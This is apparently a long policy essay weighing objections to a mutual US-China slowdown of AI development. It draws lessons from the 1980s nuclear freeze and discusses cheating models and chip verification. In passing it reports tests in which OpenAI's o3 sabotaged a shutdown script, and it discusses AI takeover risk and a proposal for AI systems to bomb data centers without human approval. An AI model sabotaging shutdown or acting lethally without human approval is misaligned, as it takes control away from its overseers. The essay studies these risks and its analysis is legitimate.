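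Their alternative needs some of the same tools as a treaty. They want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild." They acknowledge that current enforcement has gaps. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States could track chips well enough to enforce an embargo, it would have much of what it needs to monitor a treaty.

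They could fairly reply that an embargo doesn't have to be enforced as strictly as a treaty. Even if China evaded part of an embargo, it would be slowed somewhat while America continued its own development. Under a treaty, America might stop while China trained models in secret. Making this distinction would have strengthened their paper.

Above all, the paper lacks an estimate of the harm racing could do. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it had. They write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling their spread is incredibly important. Yet they recommend going as quickly as possible, without considering whether American engineers could control what they built at that speed. A treaty that China might break could still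 be better than a race if the race is dangerous enough, so they needed to compare the two to show that arms control would be a disastrous mistake.

### What if neither side can trust the other?

An agreement might also fail without anyone intending to cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, and concluded that America and its allies needed a healthy lead. Unlike Andreessen, he considered a treaty, but he thought it would be unstable because any government that understood the stakes would be tempted to break out and would fear that its rival was about to. He argued at length that superintelligence was close, but discussed treaties only briefly. Katzke and Futerman hold a similar view of superintelligence but draw the opposite conclusion.

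Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues against the mutual slowdown that supporters want, rather than a unilateral one. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he describes this slowdown as conditional and coordinated, with agreed risk thresholds and verification among the few organizations able to build the most advanced systems. He dismisses the idea of a global off switch as a cartoon.

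Amir doubts that governments would accept a slowdown. He argues that Washington would not stop if it couldn't confirm that Beijing had stopped too, and Beijing would not stop while American companies were ahead. Mistrust alone can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, so his argument doesn't depend on China being less honest than the United States.

This argument depends on neither side being able to check whether the other had slowed down. Amir supports this premise by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and visible facilities. AI requires data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy, so "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He is right about data, algorithms and talent, but he includes computing power without explaining why inspectors couldn't find a data center that draws as much electricity as a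 city. His objection is to an unverified slowdown, although he had described a verified one.

His evidence also comes from measures that only one side adopted. After the United States restricted chip exports, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC soon produced advanced chips for a Huawei phone. In June 2026, when Washington made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, the company said that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability at issue. These cases show how hard it is to contain a technology by acting alone, but they aren't evidence of how China would treat a limit that it had agreed to and that bound America equally. The chip example is still relevant to such a limit, because inspectors would find it harder to count China's chips if more of them came from Chinese factories.

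Amir prefers rules that each country benefits from keeping, whatever its rival does. He suggests requiring a human to authorize any use of lethal force and giving the major powers a direct line for crises involving AI. The direct line is the more convincing example, since a country gains nothing from a war that starts by mistake, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up something similar. The rule on lethal force may be harder to sustain. Amir notes that AI has cut the time some military decisions take from hours to minutes, and a commander who expects the enemy to fire without human authorization may not want to wait for it.

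## Did opponents of the nuclear freeze make the same mistake?

Americans had a similar argument in the early 1980s over the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their arsenals. Some opponents called this unilateral disarmament, although the Soviets would have had to stop too. President Reagan did not make that mistake in his best-known speech against the freeze.

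### What the campaign asked for

Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to "adopt a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", as quoted in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a Heritage Foundation paper attacking the campaign. The freeze also covered missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons, but it let both sides keep what they already had.

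Forsberg chose a mutual freeze deliberately. The historian Lawrence Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several peace groups were already campaigning for an American moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In December 1979 she told them that if they asked for a bilateral one instead, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

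She was right about the public. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor of a freeze. Ten states voted on one in the fall of 1982, Wisconsin in September and the others in November, and nine passed it. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, counts 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots that November. Wittner counts more local votes, but the campaign won easily by either count.

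The ballot measures and advertisements were clear that the Soviets would have to stop too. California's measure called for both countries to halt "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides." The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982) replayed a television advertisement for the measure in which the actor Judd Hirsch promised that without a way to check on the Russians, "there won't be a deal."

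### Two votes in the House

On August 5, 1982, the House of Representatives debated a resolution for a mutual, verifiable freeze followed by reductions. Opponents offered a substitute under which both countries would first cut their forces sharply to equal levels and then freeze them. The House chose the substitute by 204 votes to 202 and passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125.

Both versions of the freeze would have bound the Soviet Union. Lowenthal and Freedman observe that the two sides disagreed less about the idea of a freeze than about whether it should come before or after reductions. Anyone who called the losing version unilateral would have had to explain why the same objection didn't apply to the winning version.

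The campaign won the next vote, on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. The summary in Voteview's database of congressional votes, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, includes a declaration that the resolution did not endorse "any type" of unilateral disarmament by the United States. Members presumably wanted a written answer to an accusation they had heard often. The resolution also let the United States modernize and deploy weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, so if the Soviet Union refused, the United States would have given up nothing.

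Reagan's supporters also won a late change that would end any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a specified time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The resolution was not binding, and the Republican majority in the Senate defeated a similar one.

### Who called it unilateral disarmament?

The clearest case of confusing a mutual freeze with unilateral disarmament is *Nuclear Freeze Rehash of Rather Red Than Dead*, a column in the online archive of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly. It is undated but mentions a news conference Reagan gave at the end of March 1982. By then, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had introduced a resolution for a mutual and verifiable freeze. The column instead attacks a "U.S. nuclear freeze" and treats its supporters as the heirs of earlier "unilateral-disarmament advocates".

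The column's main evidence is that the United States had already tried a freeze. By its figures, America's intercontinental missiles stayed at 1,054 and its missile submarines at 41 from 1961 to 1981, while its B-52 bombers fell from 600 to 316. The Soviets responded by building faster. Even if this is right, it shows what happened when America stopped alone, but the senators were proposing that both countries stop.

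The figures are also misleading because they count missiles, not warheads. The United States had fitted many of its missiles with several warheads each, so it had not really frozen its arsenal. Lowenthal and Freedman say it had more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1982.

The column does contain one objection to a mutual agreement. It argues from the Munich agreement of 1938 that agreements with "greedy totalitarian dictators promote war." If that were true of all such agreements, it would rule out a freeze that both sides signed. But Munich gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia and did not limit anyone's weapons, so it is a poor guide to an arms treaty.

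Other opponents made the accusation on posters, in advertisements and on placards. College Republicans put up posters that showed Soviet troops in Red Square and urged people to support a "U.S. 'Nuclear Freeze'". In the spring of 1983, while the House was debating a mutual freeze, the preacher Jerry Falwell began placing full-page newspaper advertisements against "unilateral disarmers". At a Washington rally that March, according to TFP Newsletter's *Anti-nuclear Freeze Demonstration* (1983), one placard showed an attacker who had noticed that his enemy was unarmed.

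The placard was wrong about who would stop, and also wrong that a freeze meant disarmament. In the worst case, the Soviets would have ignored the freeze completely and the United States would have fallen behind. That is a serious worry, but the United States would still have had thousands of nuclear weapons.

*Fallacies of the Freeze People*, another column in Schlafly's archive, is harder to judge. It describes a campaign to make the United States announce a freeze first and negotiate a treaty afterward. That would have been one-sided at the start, like the AI pause Lifland wants, but it isn't what the resolutions in Congress proposed. But the column also quotes campaigners suggesting that either country could begin with "unilateral" steps to show "good faith". The campaigners therefore used the word themselves, although a small first step is very different from a whole freeze.

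The same column says that the Soviets had cheated on every treaty they made and did not care about world opinion. This is a bridging claim, but it covers every treaty and the column names only one, the SALT agreement limiting long-range missiles. The column therefore combines conflation with a proper objection that needed more evidence.

The Heritage Foundation used a different argument to link the freeze to "unilateral disarmament." Some church leaders who supported the freeze believed that even threatening to use nuclear weapons was immoral. Heritage argued that this belief required America to give up its weapons whatever the Soviets did. That is a reasonable inference, because if the threat is immoral in itself, it remains immoral even when the Soviets keep their weapons. But voters could support a freeze without holding that belief, and Heritage conceded in a footnote that most supporters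 didn't necessarily want total nuclear disarmament. Most of its paper argues against a mutual freeze on other grounds, such as that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would be very hard to verify.

Opponents had some reason to be suspicious of the campaigners. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that was one of the publishers of the "Call," had argued for immediate, unilateral nuclear disarmament since Hiroshima, according to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze*. Opponents could fairly ask whether such a group would have settled for an American freeze alone. But the text Congress was voting on required the Soviets to freeze as well.

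### Reagan's case against a mutual freeze

Reagan argued against the freeze in his "evil empire" speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida, on March 8, 1983. In the passage, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces, he said that a freeze at current levels would reward the Soviet Union for its military buildup, prevent America from modernizing its aging forces, remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate seriously about reductions, and be "virtually impossible to verify."

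The first three objections would apply even if the Soviets obeyed a freeze perfectly. The fourth is a reason to doubt that America could tell whether they were obeying. Reagan also said that an "honest freeze" would need long negotiations beforehand, so he evidently understood that the Soviets would be a party to it. He was objecting to the mutual freeze that was actually proposed, though some of his objections were better than others.

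Whether a freeze would have rewarded the Soviets depended on who was ahead, and the two arsenals were hard to compare. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, the Soviets had more launchers and larger missiles, while the Americans had more warheads and more accurate intercontinental missiles. Reagan's stronger point was that the Soviets had modernized more recently, so a freeze that treated both countries equally would have hurt the United States more as its weapons wore out. The House later dealt with part of this problem by allowing each side to replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type.

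He argued that the Soviets would have no incentive to trade away missiles unless America was about to build more. This is plausible, but the plan he preferred had the opposite problem. It put reductions before a freeze, so both countries could keep building while they talked, and critics warned that this would make reductions harder to reach.

Lowenthal and Freedman are more exact about verification than Reagan was. Satellites and other remote methods could detect missile deployment fairly easily, and could also detect full flight tests. Tests of single components were much harder to detect, although a country that tested only components would be less sure that its missiles worked. Production was also hard to monitor, especially if a factory stood near the launch sites. Some Soviet silos could be reused after a launch, so spare missiles hidden nearby could have been a threat. Inspectors on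 the ground might have helped, but the Soviet Union had often refused to admit them. "Virtually impossible" was therefore too strong for deployment and flight tests, but closer to the truth for production.

Other opponents had the mutual proposal in mind. John Rousselot, a Republican congressman from California, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he would favor a freeze based on true equality and proper monitoring. But he doubted that the Soviets would keep one, and said they had committed 17 or 18 major violations of the first SALT agreement. On the same program, the president of Gallup said that close to 70% of Americans supported a bilateral, verifiable freeze, but that 60% didn't trust the Soviets to keep their side of it. The public seems to have understood that the freeze was mutual but worried that the Soviets would cheat.

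Reagan was less careful at other times. In the fall of 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America had inspired the freeze movement, and then that foreign agents had helped start it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. Accusations like these are irrelevant to whether a freeze would work.

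### Where "unilateral" was accurate

The term "unilateral disarmament" was used as a description before it became an insult, and in Britain it was often accurate. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons without waiting for other countries. The Labour Party's conference voted for that policy in 1960, against its leader's wishes, and reversed the decision a year later. The party adopted the policy again in the early 1980s. Supporters called themselves unilateralists, and their opponents could use the word without misrepresenting them.

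The best-known British objection came from Aneurin Bevan, a leader of Labour's left wing. In 1957 he told the party that renouncing the bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". He meant that Britain would have nothing left to bargain with. This was a fair reply, because his opponents were proposing that Britain disarm first. It would not have applied to Forsberg's freeze, which let both sides keep their arsenals.

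Even when a policy was accurately called unilateral disarmament, the label did not settle whether it was wise. If Britain had disarmed, the United States would still have had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack on its allies, whereas American disarmament would have left the Western side with only the small British and French arsenals.

Americans may have confused the two movements partly because both held marches in the same years. The History News Network quotes Reagan recalling "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in West Germany and other European countries. An American who read about the European protests could easily have assumed that the marchers in New York wanted the same thing.

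### What the later treaties settle

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty and to reduce their long-range arsenals in START I, signed in 1991. These treaties disproved the broadest claim against the freeze, that no arms agreement with Moscow could be worth having. They also showed that the Soviets would accept inspectors under the right conditions, but not that they would have accepted the freeze in 1983, two years before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

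Both sides claimed credit. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and argued that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them. He gives much of the credit to Gorbachev and the disarmament movement, whose leaders Gorbachev often met. But Wittner also says the freeze campaign lost momentum after 1983, which makes its part in a treaty signed in 1987 hard to measure.

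Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* claims that a freeze would have left Soviet SS-20 missiles in place and stopped America from deploying its own in response, so the Soviets would never have agreed to give theirs up in the INF Treaty. This may be right, but it can't be tested, and the freeze resolutions also called for reductions afterward. Even if Reagan's buildup did produce the treaties, opponents were still wrong to call a mutual freeze unilateral.

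### Missiles and AI models

The freeze is a useful precedent for how people argue about mutual restraint, but weaker evidence of whether restraint on AI would work. Satellites can photograph missile silos and find large data centers, but a data center looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions. In this respect, AI training is more like missile production, the hardest part of the freeze to monitor, than missile deployment.

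Limiting the wrong thing is also a greater danger with AI than with nuclear weapons. The first SALT agreement limited launchers, but the United States could still put more warheads on each missile. Similarly, under a limit on chips, developers could still build more capable AI by improving their algorithms.

Cheating might also matter more with AI. In 1982 each superpower could already destroy the other many times over, so a few hundred hidden missiles would probably not have won a war. A secret training run might win one if it produced a superintelligence that its makers could control. On the other hand, the Cold War powers had one less reason to stop than AI developers do, because an extra missile was not going to escape its owner's control.

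Civilians would also have lost very little from a freeze on missiles, and Michigan's ballot measure proposed spending the savings on them. A long halt to new AI models, however, would deprive hospitals and businesses of improvements.

The biggest political difference is who is ahead. Reagan feared that a freeze would lock America into second place. The United States now leads in AI, so if it and China stopped training on the same day, China would have more reason to complain that the freeze rewarded the other side's buildup.

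## What must an objection show to count against a mutual agreement?

Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would be bad for America even if the Soviets kept it, and that nobody could be sure they were keeping it. Both arguments, if true, count against a mutual agreement. To count against an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI, an objection must likewise support at least one of five claims:

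1. China will not agree on terms that America could accept.
2. China will cheat and gain an advantage before anyone detects it.
3. The agreement will bind the United States more tightly than China.
4. Racing would be better than the agreement even if both countries kept it fully.
5. Seeking an agreement will do harm even if none results.

"If we stop, China wins" does not support any of these by itself, because it describes a world in which only America stops. A speaker can make it relevant by adding a claim that connects it to one of them. The table gives an example of such a claim for each of the five.

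| Claim | Bridging claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceptable terms | "China would refuse inspectors or demand too much in return." | Beijing rejects a specific and reasonable offer | Beijing accepts inspections in a draft text |
| Cheating | "China could hide a training run for long enough to pull ahead." | Trial inspections miss large hidden data centers, and a short head start proves decisive | Trial inspections find them in time for America to catch up |
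| Unequal limits | "The same rule would cost us more, or only our courts would enforce it." | The terms restrict America's strengths but not China's | The terms slow both countries about equally, with penalties that don't depend on Chinese courts |
| Worse than racing even if kept | "Even an honest pause would cost more than it saved." | AI turns out to be safe, or only new models can bring huge benefits soon | Serious incidents multiply, and extra time makes AI much safer |
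| Harm from seeking a deal | "The talks themselves would weaken us." | American labs slow down while the talks drag on, or failed talks make the race fiercer | Both countries carry on as before during the talks |

Nobody can prove objections to a mutual agreement in advance, so an objector needs only enough evidence to make one of them plausible. Supporters have to meet the same standard when they say China would comply or a pause would make AI safer.

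### Refusal, unequal terms and failed talks

Many of the best recent objections concern *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power over AI across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the proposed deal between the United States and China in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both could inspect, and would jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause AI capabilities at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

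A Chinese refusal would make such a deal impossible, but it wouldn't make a conditional offer dangerous. Expecting China to refuse is a reason to expect little from talks, but anyone arguing against making an offer would need to show that the attempt does harm.

China might also sign only terms that achieve nothing. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party not only wants to avoid being overtaken but also sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security and AI as a way to strengthen the state. If so, it might accept general safety principles but reject any limit on its domestic program. That would be a good objection to a treaty that needed such a limit, but it is hard to test until someone writes down the terms. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Plan A as only half of a deal because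 it has no procedures for making decisions.

An agreement can also treat both countries identically on paper and still favor one of them. The researcher Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. By his figures, America's advantage over China in computing power would shrink from about tenfold to less than twofold by 2040. Companies would also have to publish their algorithms, so Chinese labs would catch up in software too. If the deal then collapsed and a race began, China would be much more likely to win than it is today.

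Davidson nevertheless calls this objection "far from decisive". He thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance, and he would like versions that better preserve the present balance. An objector should say which term of the agreement causes the imbalance, so that negotiators can try to change it. The imbalance might also favor the United States. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was most worried that an American intelligence or military agency would secretly break a pause, whatever the public wanted.

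Talks themselves might do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists several ways that merely pushing for a pause could backfire. The push could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition. If governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who gave them. AI companies might unite against the push, play down the risks and give safety researchers less money and influence. Bostrom adds that a failed push could do some good, for example by making more safety funding look like a moderate alternative.

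Events since 2023 don't fit the worry about credibility very well. Governments ignored that year's open letter, yet by September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had backed a slowdown. A president who already talks about winning the race would also learn little about AI's strategic importance from an offer of talks. The worry about an industry backlash is harder to dismiss, since Huang and others did push back.

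Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted to block all talks with China, arguing that many Americans who favor a pause are secretly working for Beijing. If that were true, it would count against seeking an agreement, but the commenter offered no evidence.

### How likely must cheating be to spoil a deal?

The worry about cheating allows a rough calculation. Let M be America's score if both countries keep the agreement, R its score in a race, and S its score if China cheats successfully. Let q be the chance that China cheats successfully. On average, the agreement is worth (1 − q) × M + q × S, and it beats racing as long as

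q < (M − R) / (M − S).

The top of the fraction is what America gains if both countries keep the deal instead of racing. The bottom is what America loses if China cheats successfully instead of keeping the deal. The first row below uses the illustrative scores from the original payoff table, and each other row changes one score.

| Case | M | R | S | Limit on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70 | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
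| A kept agreement is only slightly better than a race | 45 | 40 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Early detection reduces the damage from cheating | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| The race is more dangerous | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.83 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about the risk of cheating can disagree about a treaty. Suppose two officials both think China has a one-in-four chance of cheating successfully. The one who scores a kept agreement at 70 should sign, and the one who scores it at 45 should refuse. They might argue about inspectors even though their underlying disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

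The chance of successful cheating, q, also depends on whether China tries. In Gan's example, inspections that are just good enough to make cheating unprofitable would still miss about 68% of attempts. At the original scores, if China were certain to try, q would be 0.68 and America should refuse the deal. If China had a one-in-three chance of trying, q would be about 0.23 and America should accept. So an objector who shows that cheating would be easy must still say how likely China is to try.

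The formula slightly overvalues agreements because it gives a failed attempt at cheating the same score as a kept deal. A failed attempt might end the deal and restart the race. Suppose China has a 60% chance of trying to cheat, and half of all attempts succeed. With the original scores, the formula gives the agreement a score of 52. If failed attempts restart the race, the score falls to 43, barely better than racing from the start.

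Inspections cost money too. Gan assumes scores of 2.5 for a kept agreement, 1 for a race and 0.6 for being cheated, which put the limit on q at about 0.79. But the inspections needed to deter cheating would lower each country's score under the deal by about 0.86, whether or not China keeps it, and the limit would fall to about 0.34. An objection based on the cost of inspection can therefore be serious even if the inspectors are excellent.

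The damage from cheating may also grow as the agreement gets older. This is Davidson's main worry about Plan A, which would hold back software while the world kept building chips. He estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and another 100 times more by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI that improved itself would do so about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040, so a process that would otherwise have taken a year might take a couple of weeks, or even a day. If this reduced America's score for being cheated from 10 to 0, the limit on q would fall from 0.5 to 0.43.

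Davidson leans toward stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly instead, although he isn't sure which is safer. Both versions would be mutual, so he objects to one design, not to all agreements. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple model of defection, in which an agreement is more stable if cheating gains only a small lead and keeping the deal greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Limiting the lead a cheater can gain raises S, and reducing the danger raises M relative to R.

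If M is lower than R, as in deadlock, the limit on q is negative, so no amount of inspection would make the agreement worthwhile.

### When would a fully kept agreement be a mistake?

The simplest reason to reject an agreement both sides would keep is a belief that AI isn't very dangerous. The journalist Timothy B. Lee said he found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start, because he doesn't think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Lee and disagrees, but says that anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan and "say so plainly". Alexander accepts this point, writing that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

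Gan's results depend heavily on how dangerous he assumes a race would be. If a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, an agreement is worth the inspections needed to deter cheating for only a few days, or for about five months if inspections cost half as much. If the chance is 80%, the threat to restart wouldn't deter China from cheating during the first six months of the pause. A race in that period would be so deadly that the leading country would rather let a cheater continue than restart its own program, and China would know this.

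In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett objected that the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behavior of real AI systems. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Since the attack on Hugging Face, anyone who puts the danger close to zero has had to explain why such incidents won't get worse as models improve.

A low estimate of the danger also counts more against pausing now than against preparing to pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the Supporter suggests that the two countries build the means to verify a pause and agree in advance on a red line that would trigger it and on what would end it. If AI never crossed the red line, they would have paid for the preparations but lost none of AI's benefits.

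Those benefits could be enormous. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If success added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would drop to about 33%.

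This argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is a strong argument against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a temporary one. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He thinks a pause would be most useful after human-level AI exists but before companies fully deploy it, because researchers could then test the actual system. He suggests that if the United States and China were nearly tied in AI development, they might temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers were idle.

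Bostrom's figures also count only people alive today. Someone who cares about future generations will accept a longer delay to avoid extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that this narrow focus on people alive today isn't the viewpoint he would endorse all things considered.

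How much harm a delay does also depends on what the agreement allows in the meantime. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop AI from getting much better, so patients might wait decades for cures that better models could have found. Plan A would allow much more. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says that economic growth would still roughly double every year. Such growth would do a lot to answer the objection if it were likely, but Plan A describes a future that goes well, and even Mowshowitz thinks its economic projections are too optimistic.

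A temporary pause might also become permanent. In 2023, Barnett saw a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years without setting an end date. He cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. Like Decker, he doubts that a pause would end soon if governments waited for proof of safety. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today".

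Barnett's other examples are mixed. Scientists soon lifted a 1974 moratorium on research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government later lifted one on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium led to a lasting treaty in 1963, as Barnett says, but the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

Supporters of Plan A fear the opposite. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they expect a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades. Alexander notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A critic can worry both that China will break a pause and that the pause will never end, but the more likely China is to break it, the less likely it is to last forever.

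Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay, but an agreement that ended the competition would remove this protection. The objection is therefore most serious for an agreement that works well. An expiry date would help, especially if the limits lapsed unless both governments renewed them. The objection applies more strongly to the draft by Scher and colleagues than to Plan A, because the draft would stay in force until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, and nobody knows when that will be.

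Enforcing a long pause might also require frightening powers. Scher and colleagues propose capping training runs at 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $1 million when Barnett was writing. By one estimate, a run of that size could eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. As chips got cheaper and algorithms improved, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computers, and might have to stop researchers from publishing new ideas. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades.

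Alexander concedes much of this. He thinks that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, preventing it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". This is partly why he wants to finish the work within a few decades. Barnett's argument is much weaker against a pause of a few years, while the most capable models still need giant data centers. Inspecting a few hundred of those is closer to inspecting factories than to spying on citizens. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz rejects the claim that enforcing export controls on chips amounts to totalitarian surveillance, since governments already enforce such rules in many industries.

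Some enforcement plans would be alarming even without mass surveillance. Under Plan A, America would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them if America broke the deal, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would wreck much of the economy. As a possible fix, he suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. Someone could reject the plan for this reason alone, but they would need to explain why the powers to enforce a deal would be worse than a race, which Katzke and Futerman warn could also end in dictatorship.

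Finally, someone who values America's lead over China for its own sake could reject even an agreement that every party fully kept, if it would shrink that lead and they valued the lead more than the reduction in danger.

### A better version of "China will win"

A hawk who hears a proposal for a mutual pause and wants to answer "China will win" could say this instead:

"If both countries agreed to stop training, I think China would hide enough chips to build a much stronger model, and we'd find out too late to catch up. I put the chance of that at more than half. A race would be dangerous, but I don't think it would be dangerous enough to justify that risk."

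In this version, the hawk accepts that China would sign and explains how it could still win. The hawk also compares the agreement with a race, not with a world in which nothing goes wrong. Supporters could answer by showing that China couldn't hide enough chips, that inspectors would find them in time, or that a race is more dangerous than the hawk thinks.

A hawk who trusts the inspectors could make a different objection: "This treaty would make our labs publish their algorithms, so China would catch up during the pause and be ready to win if the deal collapsed." Negotiators could respond by dropping the publication rule.

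## Could cheating turn a mutual agreement into a one-sided one?

The strongest hawkish argument against a mutual pause is that China would sign it and secretly keep training. America would then have stopped alone without knowing it. To gain a lasting advantage, China would need enough hidden chips to overtake the American labs and enough time before anyone noticed. Recent studies provide fairly good evidence that inspectors could find large data centers, but they are much less reassuring about small ones and about software.

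### What inspectors would need to know

Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what people are using them for, and whether anyone is secretly researching better AI. Most proposals start with the chips, because somebody has to make, ship and power them.

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is any hardware with the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

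If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the limit on training, while 10,000 would take little more than a day. The draft can therefore leave out very small collections of chips, but one large site that inspectors missed could break the limit many times over.

Other proposals set the limit higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with specific limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A higher limit is easier to police, because a violator needs more chips to exceed it, but it also permits more capable models.

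### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the special memory they use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few companies could record each chip and track it to a registered data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, since governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track.

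China's own factories would have to admit inspectors too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that a new American policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million Nvidia H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. It also warns that the United States has little leverage to audit chips once they are in China. A treaty would give American inspectors a right to visit that an exporter doesn't have. Beijing could still turn them away, but a refusal would warn the United States of possible cheating.

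Chips made before the agreement are harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on data from Epoch AI, count 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites.

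Governments would therefore have to look for the buildings as well. How well this works depends on size.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What it looks like from outside | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual on such a small building | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | Much harder |
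| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

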